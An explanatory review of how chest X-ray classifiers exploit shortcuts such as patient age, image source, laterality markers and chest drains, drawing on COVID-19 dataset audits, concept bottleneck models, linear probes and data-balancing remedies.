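# Age and Other Shortcuts in Chest X-ray Classifiers, and Whether Concept Bottlenecks Reduce Them

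## Chest X-ray classifiers, shortcuts and concept bottlenecks

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each disease or finding it covers, for instance 0.8 for pneumonia. Current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings learned from example images. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports that these networks now match or beat radiologists on certain findings, including atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. It also cites a trial in which an AI triage system cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. Hospitals have nevertheless adopted the technology more slowly than people expected, partly because a model that does well on images from one institution often does worse on images from another.

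Some of that loss occurs because a network can perform well by picking up something that accompanies the disease in its training images, such as the patient's age or the hospital's equipment. It then fails on patients for whom that association doesn't hold. *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a healthy older person whose X-ray a classifier may label as COVID-19 because of age. To address this, the paper makes the network score named clinical findings first and then diagnose from those scores alone.

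### How a classifier learns from labelled X-rays

Training requires images with known answers. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a typical run in *CheXpert*. They fed X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, 16 at a time, to a standard image network called DenseNet121, which gave a probability for each of 14 observations. After each batch, an algorithm called an optimiser shifted every setting in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the error. They ran the whole training set through the network three times.

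The error measure is binary cross-entropy. For one observation with label *y* (1 if present, 0 if absent) and predicted probability *p*, it is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the patient is sick, the loss is about 0.1 when the network outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 when it outputs 0.1. Training adjusts the network's settings to make the total loss small.

That formula contains only the label and the predicted probability, so the loss doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence came from or whether a doctor would accept it. A shadow in the lung and signs of age in the skeleton lower the loss equally well if they accompany the label equally often. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to discriminative learning itself. The only goal of such training is to tell the classes apart, so a model can use any feature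 that separates them in the given data.

They demonstrate the point with a toy experiment. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the training pictures (the shape, the number of white pixels, the position), and nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended one. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for example by a metal token that staff at a particular hospital placed in the image. It could make a reasonably good prediction from the hospital and how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help much, since very large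 datasets usually contain such regularities too.

### Shortcuts, and two kinds of test

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In a *confounded dataset*, the disease label is correlated with another attribute, such as age or source hospital, which a classifier can use as a shortcut.

The usual way of testing a classifier cannot expose a shortcut. Developers split their images at random into a training set and a test set, and a random split of a confounded dataset gives a test set with the same confounding. This is a *matching test*, which papers call in-domain. A *reversed test*, or out-of-domain test in the papers, turns the link between attribute and disease round. (Out-of-domain can mean other kinds of change as well, such as a new hospital, but in the age experiments it means reversal.)

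Small numbers make the difference plain. Take a matching test of 200 patients in which age and disease go together as they did in training:

| | Healthy | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 90 | 10 |
| Old | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the model cannot detect disease and has learned only to label old patients sick and young patients healthy. It is right about the 90 healthy young patients and the 90 sick old ones, so its *accuracy*, the share of patients it labels correctly, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. If we swap the 90s and the 10s, the same rule is right about only 20 patients out of 200, so accuracy falls to 10% even though the model's ability to detect disease has not changed.

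A second model that does not use age and diagnoses 80% of patients correctly in every cell of the table scores 80% on both tests. Anyone who chooses between the two models by the matching test will pick the first, even though it uses no signs of the disease.

Yan and colleagues built real datasets on this plan. In NIH-age, the training set held normal X-rays from patients aged 16 or under and abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, and the test set held the opposite combinations. NIH-agemix weakened the link in training to 90% and 10%, as in the table. An ordinary network trained from image to label classified 3.3% of the NIH-age test images correctly, and 13.8% on NIH-agemix. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made their own age dataset from the same NIH images. Their fully trained network, a vision transformer, scored 97.4% on the test set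 that matched the training set and 3.2% on the reversed one. They built similar chest X-ray datasets around sex, race, the patient's position during the scan, and the collection the image came from.

Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so guessing scores 50% on these tests. A score far below 50% therefore means that the model has learned real information about something other than disease. A score of 50% is ambiguous. It could come from a model that guesses blindly, or from one that diagnoses half the patients perfectly and relies on age for the rest, if the link between age and disease is completely reversed in the test.

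Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. In the largest NIH collection, 1,353 of 112,120 images carry the pneumonia label, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be right almost 99% of the time. Many medical papers therefore report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. It needs no cut-off between "sick" and "healthy", and it is not inflated when a disease is rare. However, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUROC. In the example above, the age rule has an AUROC of 0.90 on the matching test and 0.10 on the reversed one.

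### The concept bottleneck model

An ordinary classifier uses one trained component to go from image to diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that splits the classifier into two parts. A *concept detector* *g* turns the image *x* into a list of scores, *c* = *g*(*x*), one for each *concept*, meaning a named finding that can be seen on an X-ray. A *final layer* *f* then turns the scores into the label, *y* = *f*(*c*), so the complete model is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

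Their medical example was grading the severity of knee osteoarthritis. The ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also use to assign the grade. On a chest X-ray, a concept might be ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung that is common in COVID-19. The final layer is often a weighted sum, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the products, and the total determines the diagnosis. If ground-glass opacity has a large positive weight, a high score for it pushes the result towards disease.

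The final layer receives only the concept scores, not the image. This is why people hope that a bottleneck will keep age out of the diagnosis, and why a doctor can correct a wrong score and see the diagnosis change.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- In *independent* training, the detector learns to predict the concept labels, and the final layer learns separately to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. The final layer meets the detector's imperfect scores only when the model is in use.
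- In *sequential* training, the detector learns first, in the same way. The final layer then learns from the detector's scores and can adapt to its mistakes.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn at once. The quantity to minimise is the diagnosis loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number the developer sets. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model turns into an ordinary classifier with no pressure to respect the concepts. As λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential version.

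On the knee X-rays, the choice of training method made little difference to accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.435 grade points with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, naming bird species from photographs, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network. About 24% of their answers were wrong with independent or sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

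The choice may matter more for shortcuts than those figures suggest. With independent training, the final layer learns only from the presence, absence or grade of each finding. With the other two methods, it learns from the detector's raw scores, which can contain information beyond the findings they are named after. This extra information is called *leakage*.

### Who decides whether a finding is present

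All three training methods require every training image to be labeled with the concepts it shows. Radiologists had labeled the knee images this way, but chest X-ray collections rarely come with such detailed labels, and having experts add them is slow and expensive.

Yan and colleagues replaced the annotators with two existing models. They prompted GPT-4, a large language model, for visual attributes that help to recognise each disease on a chest X-ray, and it produced phrases such as "peripheral ground-glass opacities". They then scored each phrase against the X-ray using BioViL, a *vision-language model*, or network trained on pairs of images and texts to measure how well a phrase fits an image. BioViL converts the phrase and each region of the X-ray into separate lists of numbers. The similarity between the phrase and a region is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the concept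 score is the average similarity over all regions. Yan and colleagues trained only the final weighted sum.

The method avoids the expense of radiologists' annotations and works for any finding that can be put into words. But its similarity scores measure how closely an X-ray fits a phrase according to BioViL, whereas an annotation records a radiologist's judgement of whether the patient has the finding, such as fluid around the lung. If BioViL associates the phrase with the look of an elderly chest, the score will rise with age.

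Yang and colleagues used a language model to decide, for each concept, whether a radiologist's written report implied the finding. The labels were therefore based on a doctor's reading of the X-ray, although the model assigned them. The team then trained a small detector for each concept on the corresponding images.

### The linear probe as a yardstick

A fair test of whether the named findings make any difference compares the bottleneck with a baseline that doesn't use them, usually a *linear probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as measuring instruments and compared them to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. The researcher freezes a trained network's weights, takes the list of numbers *h* that one of its layers produces for an image (its features), and fits a simple weighted-sum classifier,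 softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to predict a label. *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and softmax converts the sums into probabilities. The label can be something other than a disease. For example, if a probe predicts age well, the features contain information about age.

In the X-ray studies, the probe predicts the diagnosis from a weighted sum of a frozen medical network's features. The bottleneck is similar but has named findings between the features and the weighted sum. On the NIH-age test of Yan and colleagues, a probe on BioViL's features got 9.4% right. On the age dataset of Yang and colleagues, a probe scored 95.0% on the matching test and 11.4% on the reversed one. So neither pretraining on medical images nor training only a weighted sum removes the reliance on age. A bottleneck has to beat these numbers to support a claim that it reduces that reliance.

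### The public image collections

Five collections supply most of the images in the studies of shortcuts and bottlenecks.

NIH-CXR14 (ChestX-ray14) contains 112,120 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, released a version with eight disease labels and then extended it to 14. They used software to extract the labels from radiology reports. When they checked the software against 900 hand-annotated reports, about 94% of the findings it flagged were correct, and it detected about 94% of those present. Matsuo and colleagues note, however, that later work found enough noise in the labels to harm models trained on them.

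CheXpert holds 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Its 14 labels also come from reports, with a separate "uncertain" value for cases where the radiologist hedged.

MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, pairs 377,110 X-rays with 227,835 full written reports, according to Matsuo and colleagues. This pairing makes it the natural source for training concept detectors. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released a labeled version in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*.

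The PadChest dataset comes from San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain. It contains 168,861 images, which 18 radiologists reported on between 2009 and 2017 (*PadChest*, 2019).

The smallest of the five is a set of 5,863 X-rays from Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China, each labelled as pneumonia or normal. All its patients were between one and five years old, which is a problem when someone combines these images with X-rays of adults with COVID-19.

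## How age came to predict COVID-19 in X-ray datasets

When COVID-19 appeared, there was no large public archive of X-rays from infected patients. Researchers training classifiers in early 2020 took COVID-19 images from wherever they could find them and comparison images from existing collections. The most popular COVID-19 set, which Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues shared on GitHub, contained images from scientific articles and websites. The comparison images often came from NIH-CXR14 or from the Guangzhou set of X-rays of children aged one to five.

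Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched the year's literature on chest X-rays and CT scans and found 61 papers documented well enough to review in detail. Sixteen of them used the Guangzhou children as a comparison group, often without mentioning their ages. The reviewers warn that a model trained on adults with COVID-19 and young children with pneumonia will probably score too well, because it only has to tell adults from children. They judged none of the models in the 61 papers fit for clinical use.

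Readers of those papers had little chance of noticing the age difference, because 26 of the 37 deep learning papers in the review did not report the demographics of their training and test groups. People also repackaged old collections under new names, creating what the reviewers call "Frankenstein datasets", and many papers credited the Guangzhou images to the person who had uploaded a copy to the data-sharing site Kaggle. *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets* (Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) lists these comparisons of elderly patients with children among the egregious examples of confounding in the field.

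In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) examined 19 COVID-19 datasets and found that the most common combination was Cohen's images with X-rays of children from Guangzhou. The patients in Cohen's set had a mean age of 54 years (standard deviation 17). Cohen's set was also smaller, with 654 images against 5,860, and came mainly from Europe rather than China.

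### How a healthy 75-year-old gets a positive label

Suppose the COVID-19 X-rays in a training set all come from adults, and the rest come from young children, some healthy and some with pneumonia. Both classes include hazy lungs, because other kinds of pneumonia cause haze too. Adult anatomy appears only in the COVID-19 class, so anatomy separates the classes perfectly, while haze separates them only partly. Training therefore lowers the loss most by giving anatomy more weight than haze.

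Suppose the network learns the score 4 × (adult chest) + 1 × (hazy lungs) − 2, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is the logarithm of the odds of COVID-19, and it converts to a probability as follows.

| Patient | In the training set? | Score | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with COVID-19 | yes | 3 | 0.95 |
| Child with pneumonia | yes | −1 | 0.27 |
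| Healthy child | yes | −2 | 0.12 |
| Healthy 75-year-old | no | 2 | 0.88 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network classifies all three kinds of training patient correctly and does well on a matching test set. But it labels the healthy 75-year-old positive because the training set had no healthy adults, so no example reduced the weight on anatomy.

In this example, a healthy 30-year-old would get the same score. Old age in particular becomes a shortcut when the comparison patients are adults but younger than the infected patients, or when the network relies on features that keep changing throughout adulthood.

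Chest X-rays show many signs of age, and Arias-Garzón and colleagues list several from the medical literature. In older people, the chest wall muscles get thinner, so the lungs look more transparent on an X-ray. The upper spine curves and the breastbone bulges forward, which gives a "barrel chest". Bone density changes, the muscle of the heart's left ventricle grows, and the air spaces in the lungs widen unevenly. A child's X-ray often includes parts of the body besides the chest, and babies tend to lie rotated or to move. The lungs do not finish maturing until about age 20 in women and 25 in men. A network could use these cues, but listing them does not establish which ones any particular network used.

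### The audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee

The best-known investigation of the 2020 models is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), from the University of Washington. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the method behind many published classifiers, then checked what the resulting networks relied on. They pretrained DenseNet-121 on everyday photographs and then trained it to predict COVID-19 alongside the 14 NIH findings.

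They built two datasets. For Dataset I, they followed the usual practice, combining 408 COVID-19 images of 262 patients from Cohen's collection with 112,120 NIH images of 30,805 patients without the disease. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with both classes from the Valencian region of Spain. It had 1,596 COVID-19 images of 1,015 patients from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 96,270 images of 63,939 patients from PadChest. Before training, they dropped side views and images of patients lying down.

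In both datasets, every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the collections predicts the label perfectly. A common remedy, training a network to ignore where an image came from, doesn't work here because source and disease coincide exactly, so the network would also have to ignore the disease.

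The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same dataset. On Dataset II they lost half their predictive performance, which presumably means half of their AUROC's margin above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I gave a similar drop. This surprised the team, who had expected Dataset II to offer fewer shortcuts because its images came from a single region. But within Dataset II, the PadChest images came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, and the two collections covered different years.

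A drop like this could have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. To test whether a large network was memorising too much, they tried a smaller network and a plain weighted sum of fixed image features, and the gap was no smaller. They also tested whether the gap came from different definitions of "COVID-19" in the two datasets, since images in journal articles tend to show obvious disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

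### Markers, shoulders and generated images

To find out what the networks used instead, the team first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributes to the prediction. Their method gradually turns a reference image into the patient's image and adds up each pixel's effect on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, a small letter or token that shows which side of the patient is left or right. The style of this marker differed between the collections. The maps also highlighted arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

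The second method used generative networks. One network learned to alter negative X-rays until they looked like positive ones, and another learned the opposite. Training also required that altering an image and then altering it back should restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The networks increased or decreased the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect for COVID-19, so the images contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers reliably switched to the other label when given the altered X-rays.

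Editing an image by hand directly tests what matters to a network, which saliency maps and generated images only suggest. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, shrinking the predicted odds by a factor of nearly 300, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, increasing the odds about a millionfold. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that the editing itself was very unlikely to cause changes this large (p = 0.001 and p = 0.005). In another negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, and the log odds rose by 6.57. These effects were measured in single examples, not averaged over many patients, but they show that changing a marker or moving the shoulders can greatly change the prediction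 with no change in the lungs.

DeGrave and Janizek later told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that they had audited hundreds of model variants. They said that changing the network's architecture had made little difference compared with the large effect of changing the data. They recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

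### Why a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut

Testing on images from a new hospital, which developers often treat as the decisive check, can expose a shortcut that only one hospital has, such as a marker style, but not one that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found several candidates for shared shortcuts. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front, still worked well at the other hospitals. If infected patients differ from the others in those respects at both hospitals, a classifier can use the difference at both. The shoulder position also carried over between Dataset I and Dataset II.

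Beam direction is an especially plausible shortcut. Roberts and colleagues point out that staff usually X-ray very sick, immobile patients from front to back because this is more practical, so at almost any hospital the direction can predict how severe the disease is.

The same reasoning applies to age. If the infected patients at two hospitals are older than the comparison patients, a network that reads age will do well at both. Only a test in which that age difference is reversed would expose the problem. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the total performance, even though half of it survived external testing.

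### Audits with the lungs removed and the sources swapped

Other groups looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish pneumonia from controls while erasing more and more of the lung area. If a dataset has no shortcuts, AUROC should approach 0.5 once the lungs are completely erased. It stayed near 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on a pneumonia set made from NIH images, and 0.74 on CheXpert. The outline of the erased area could have revealed the diagnosis, so the team repeated the PadChest test with plain rectangles and found no significant difference.

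They also combined 424 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 4,878 CheXpert controls. Removing the lungs made little difference there either. Roberts and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, whose networks identified an image's source without the lungs, with AUROCs from 0.92 to nearly 1. These experiments show that the rest of the image predicts the label, but not whether the networks rely on equipment or anatomy. The bones and soft tissue outside the lungs also carry signs of age.

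Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, reversed the link between source and disease. They started with two datasets. BIMCV's positive and negative images came from the same 11 Spanish medical centres, and each image had a laboratory test from the same day. COVIDx, a popular mixture, took all its negatives from one collection and its positives from five others. They then swapped the negative images between these datasets to make two more mixtures. Every test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images.

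The table shows the range across four networks. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of COVID-19 images that the network detects.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
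| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | same sources | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | sources swapped | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | same sources | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | sources swapped | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

The rows with swapped sources are reversed tests in which the attribute is the image's source. In the last row, the VGG19 network found about 15 of the 300 COVID-19 images and wrongly flagged about 135 of the other 300. It was therefore correct on roughly 180 of 600 images, or 30%, where guessing would give 50%. The networks had learned to classify images by source, and they kept doing so after the swap, when the source indicated the wrong class.

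Bias remained even when Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs before training. Networks trained on COVIDx still had a precision of 0.95 to 0.98 on COVIDx but only 0.61 to 0.63 on BIMCV. The researchers attribute the remaining bias to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which persisted even though they had standardised the brightness of every image.

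### Detectors for sharpness and contrast

If overall image quality is a shortcut, researchers should be able to measure it without training a COVID-19 classifier. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them randomly into two halves, and changed the sharpness or contrast of one half. A network that learned to tell the halves apart could only be using that change, since none of the images showed disease.

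They then tested the detectors on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system that had collected both classes at the same hospitals over the same months. A good detector should not be able to separate these classes, and the AUROCs were close to 0.5. After the team added a difference in sharpness or contrast between the classes, the detectors separated them perfectly.

The sharpness detector separated COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with an AUROC of 0.81, though neither had been trained on any COVID-19 images. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled (BIMCV, one from the University of Wisconsin, and MIDRC, a large multi-hospital collection), their AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

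Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx model had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on other datasets. Its 0.78 is a more realistic estimate than the COVIDx model's 1.00 of how well a network could learn to detect COVID-19 from such X-rays.

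### Chest drains and pneumothorax

Shortcuts also arise when all the images come from the same hospital. A pneumothorax is a collapse of the lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is plainly visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the pneumothorax images it studied in NIH-CXR14 contained a drain. The paper's classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, so it performed worst on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

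Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the test with different data in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). They trained networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax. They tested the networks on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and varied whether the positive images showed drains. Two data science students labelled the drains in CheXpert, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the labels for NIH-CXR14.

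| Test set | Training images | AUROC, all positives with drains | AUROC, all positives without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH-CXR14 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| NIH-CXR14 | 24,000 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Six times as much training data improved every score but closed little of the gap. On NIH-CXR14 the difference was still about 0.16.

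Part of this gap may arise because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are also easier to see. The test sets also contained no patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, so the experiment could not count the false alarms that a drain causes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that CheXpert classifiers performed significantly differently for men and women, who had drains at different rates, and that the difference was no longer significant once the test set had equal rates for both. The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives AUROCs on NIH-CXR14 of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a vision-language model.

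### The evidence on age itself

Most of these experiments measured something other than age. DeGrave and colleagues edited markers and shoulders, Dhont and colleagues swapped sources, and Zhang and colleagues altered sharpness and contrast. The example of an elderly patient comes from an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, in which DeGrave said that a system might judge someone to be elderly and infer COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older patients. He said such a shortcut is "not wrong per se", but objected that a doctor expects the result to reflect patterns of disease in the image and cannot see that it reflects age. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age would then count it twice.

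*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence that networks can read age and body mass index from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Networks trained on data in which such an attribute correlated with the diagnosis exploited it, and did poorly on patients for whom the correlation did not hold. The reversed tests by Yan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, with scores near 3%, confirm this for more extreme datasets.

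Arias-Garzón and colleagues compared errors by age group in a network trained only on Cohen's collection, a real COVID-19 dataset that also includes patients with other diseases. The network reached 96.19% accuracy on all 866 images, including the 704 used for training. Using Aequitas, a fairness-auditing program, they found a false positive rate of 5.2% for patients aged 76 to 95 and 2.5% for those aged 36 to 56.

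The team coded COVID-19 as 0 and everything else as 1, so a "false positive" here seems to be a COVID-19 image that the network classified as something else, not a healthy person labelled as having COVID-19. On this reading, the network missed the disease about twice as often in the oldest group, which is the opposite of what the children-and-adults datasets would lead one to expect.

Many of the 2020 datasets separated the classes almost completely by age, and networks readily use age when it predicts the label. The case against these datasets is therefore strong, but it is partly indirect because none of these studies counted how many healthy older people a published COVID-19 classifier had mislabelled. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, since hospitals relied on laboratory tests. At least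 one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Public datasets since the pandemic

Better COVID-19 collections have since replaced the improvised mixtures of 2020. MIDRC contained 6,453 positive and 20,072 negative images from many institutions when Zhang and colleagues downloaded it in December 2022. They found no problems in MIDRC or BIMCV, but they checked only sharpness and contrast, so their result does not show whether the infected patients in those collections are older than the others.

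The general collections have changed less. Researchers still use NIH-CXR14 and PadChest in 2026, and NIH-CXR14 still has no drain labels, although a separate dataset called NEATX provides them for a subset of its images. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), researchers had to train a drain detector on that subset and use it to label the other images before they could study the shortcut. The detector found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall, but nobody checked its labels for the other images by hand.

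Age is easier to deal with because NIH-CXR14, CheXpert and PadChest all record it. A researcher can check whether sick and healthy patients differ in age, select groups of matching age, or build a test set that reverses the age difference. The Guangzhou set does not record individual patients' ages, and because all its patients are small children, no selection from it could match a group of adults.

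## The case for correcting the data and the training

A network trained on sick adults and healthy children learns to use anatomy because doing so lowers the loss. On one view, the network is working as designed, and developers should correct the images and the loss, where the fault lies. Comparisons of architectures, such as the one by DeGrave and colleagues, support this view. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites another comparison, in which Rafferty and Rajan tested networks across MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH-CXR14 and PadChest. No architecture performed consistently well across these collections, and Rafferty and Rajan attributed the failures mainly to the datasets.

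The simplest correction is to select training patients so that the sick and healthy groups have similar ages. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps.

### Turning age information up and down

The team trained networks on NIH-CXR14 to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis, or any abnormality. They then used a linear probe to predict the patient's age from each network's features. For the effusion network, the probe was off by 11.9 years on average. The average error is 13.6 years when guessing the mean age for everyone, and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age from the start. The effusion network had therefore learned some information about age, even though its training labels did not include age.

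They also measured how the networks' errors varied with age. They fitted one curve for the chance of a positive call at each age among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. The average steepness of the two curves, *s*, is zero if neither error rate rises or falls with age. Over a gap of Δ*a* years, the disparity in performance is roughly e^(*s*Δ*a*) − 1. The original networks had values of *s* between 0.01 and 0.02, which is a disparity of about 11% to 22% per decade.

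These two measurements don't show that age information causes the disparity. To test that, Brown and colleagues gave the network a second output that predicted age from the same features used for the diagnosis. During training, each output produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the shared settings to reduce that output's error. The team multiplied the age gradient by a factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, while a negative one, known as *gradient reversal*, adjusts the settings to make age harder to predict. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random starts each. If disparity rises and falls with the amount of age information, the models are using age as a shortcut.

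They ran this test on the original data and on two altered versions. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they matched the ages of patients with and without effusion.

| Training data | Age gap between classes | Mean AUROC | Correlation between age error and disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
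| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means models with less age information had smaller disparities. The correlation was weak in the original data, strong in the biased data and absent in the balanced data. AUROC was highest on the biased data, where age was more predictive of the label.

Models with similar amounts of age information had very different disparities depending on their training data. Among models whose probes predicted age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the 24 trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade, while the 43 trained on biased data averaged 47%. These percentages are changes in odds. If a model with a 47% disparity detected 80% of effusions at age 50, it would detect about 73% at age 40 and 85% at age 60.

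Balancing the data removed nearly all the disparity without lowering AUROC. Gradient reversal on the biased data only halved *s* and slightly reduced performance.

### Why encoding age is different from using it

The comparison at equal age information shows that a network can encode age without relying on it. Suppose the final layer computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum *w·h* of the features *h*, while a probe reads age from the same features as *v·h*. An accurate probe shows that suitable weights *v* exist, but it gives no information about *w*, which determines the diagnosis. In balanced data, age doesn't help predict the label, so training doesn't favor a *w* that responds to it. The features may still reveal age, for instance because the shape of the chest, which varies with age, helps the network interpret the rest of the image.

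Brown and colleagues studied a model for skin conditions that strongly encoded age. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Surprisingly, changing the amount of age information in the model had no significant effect on this disparity. The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as a condition looking different in some groups or the training data containing too few examples from those groups.

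*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 methods for detecting demographic information in a network's features. In seven networks tested on CheXpert, six or seven of the methods flagged age, but three of the 13 also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no such signal. Without those three, the count was three or four out of ten on CheXpert and two out of ten on MIMIC-CXR. Cajas and colleagues caution that even a genuine detection doesn't prove that a model relies on the attribute or harms anyone. An audit of features alone therefore identifies a risk, which an intervention like the one by Brown and colleagues can then test.

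### Age as a legitimate cause of risk

Many lung and heart conditions are more common in older people, so removing every influence of age can make a model worse. Suppose a disease affects 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients at a hospital, and a haze on the X-ray is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. A young patient with the haze then has a 17% chance of disease, and an old patient with it has a 50% chance. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

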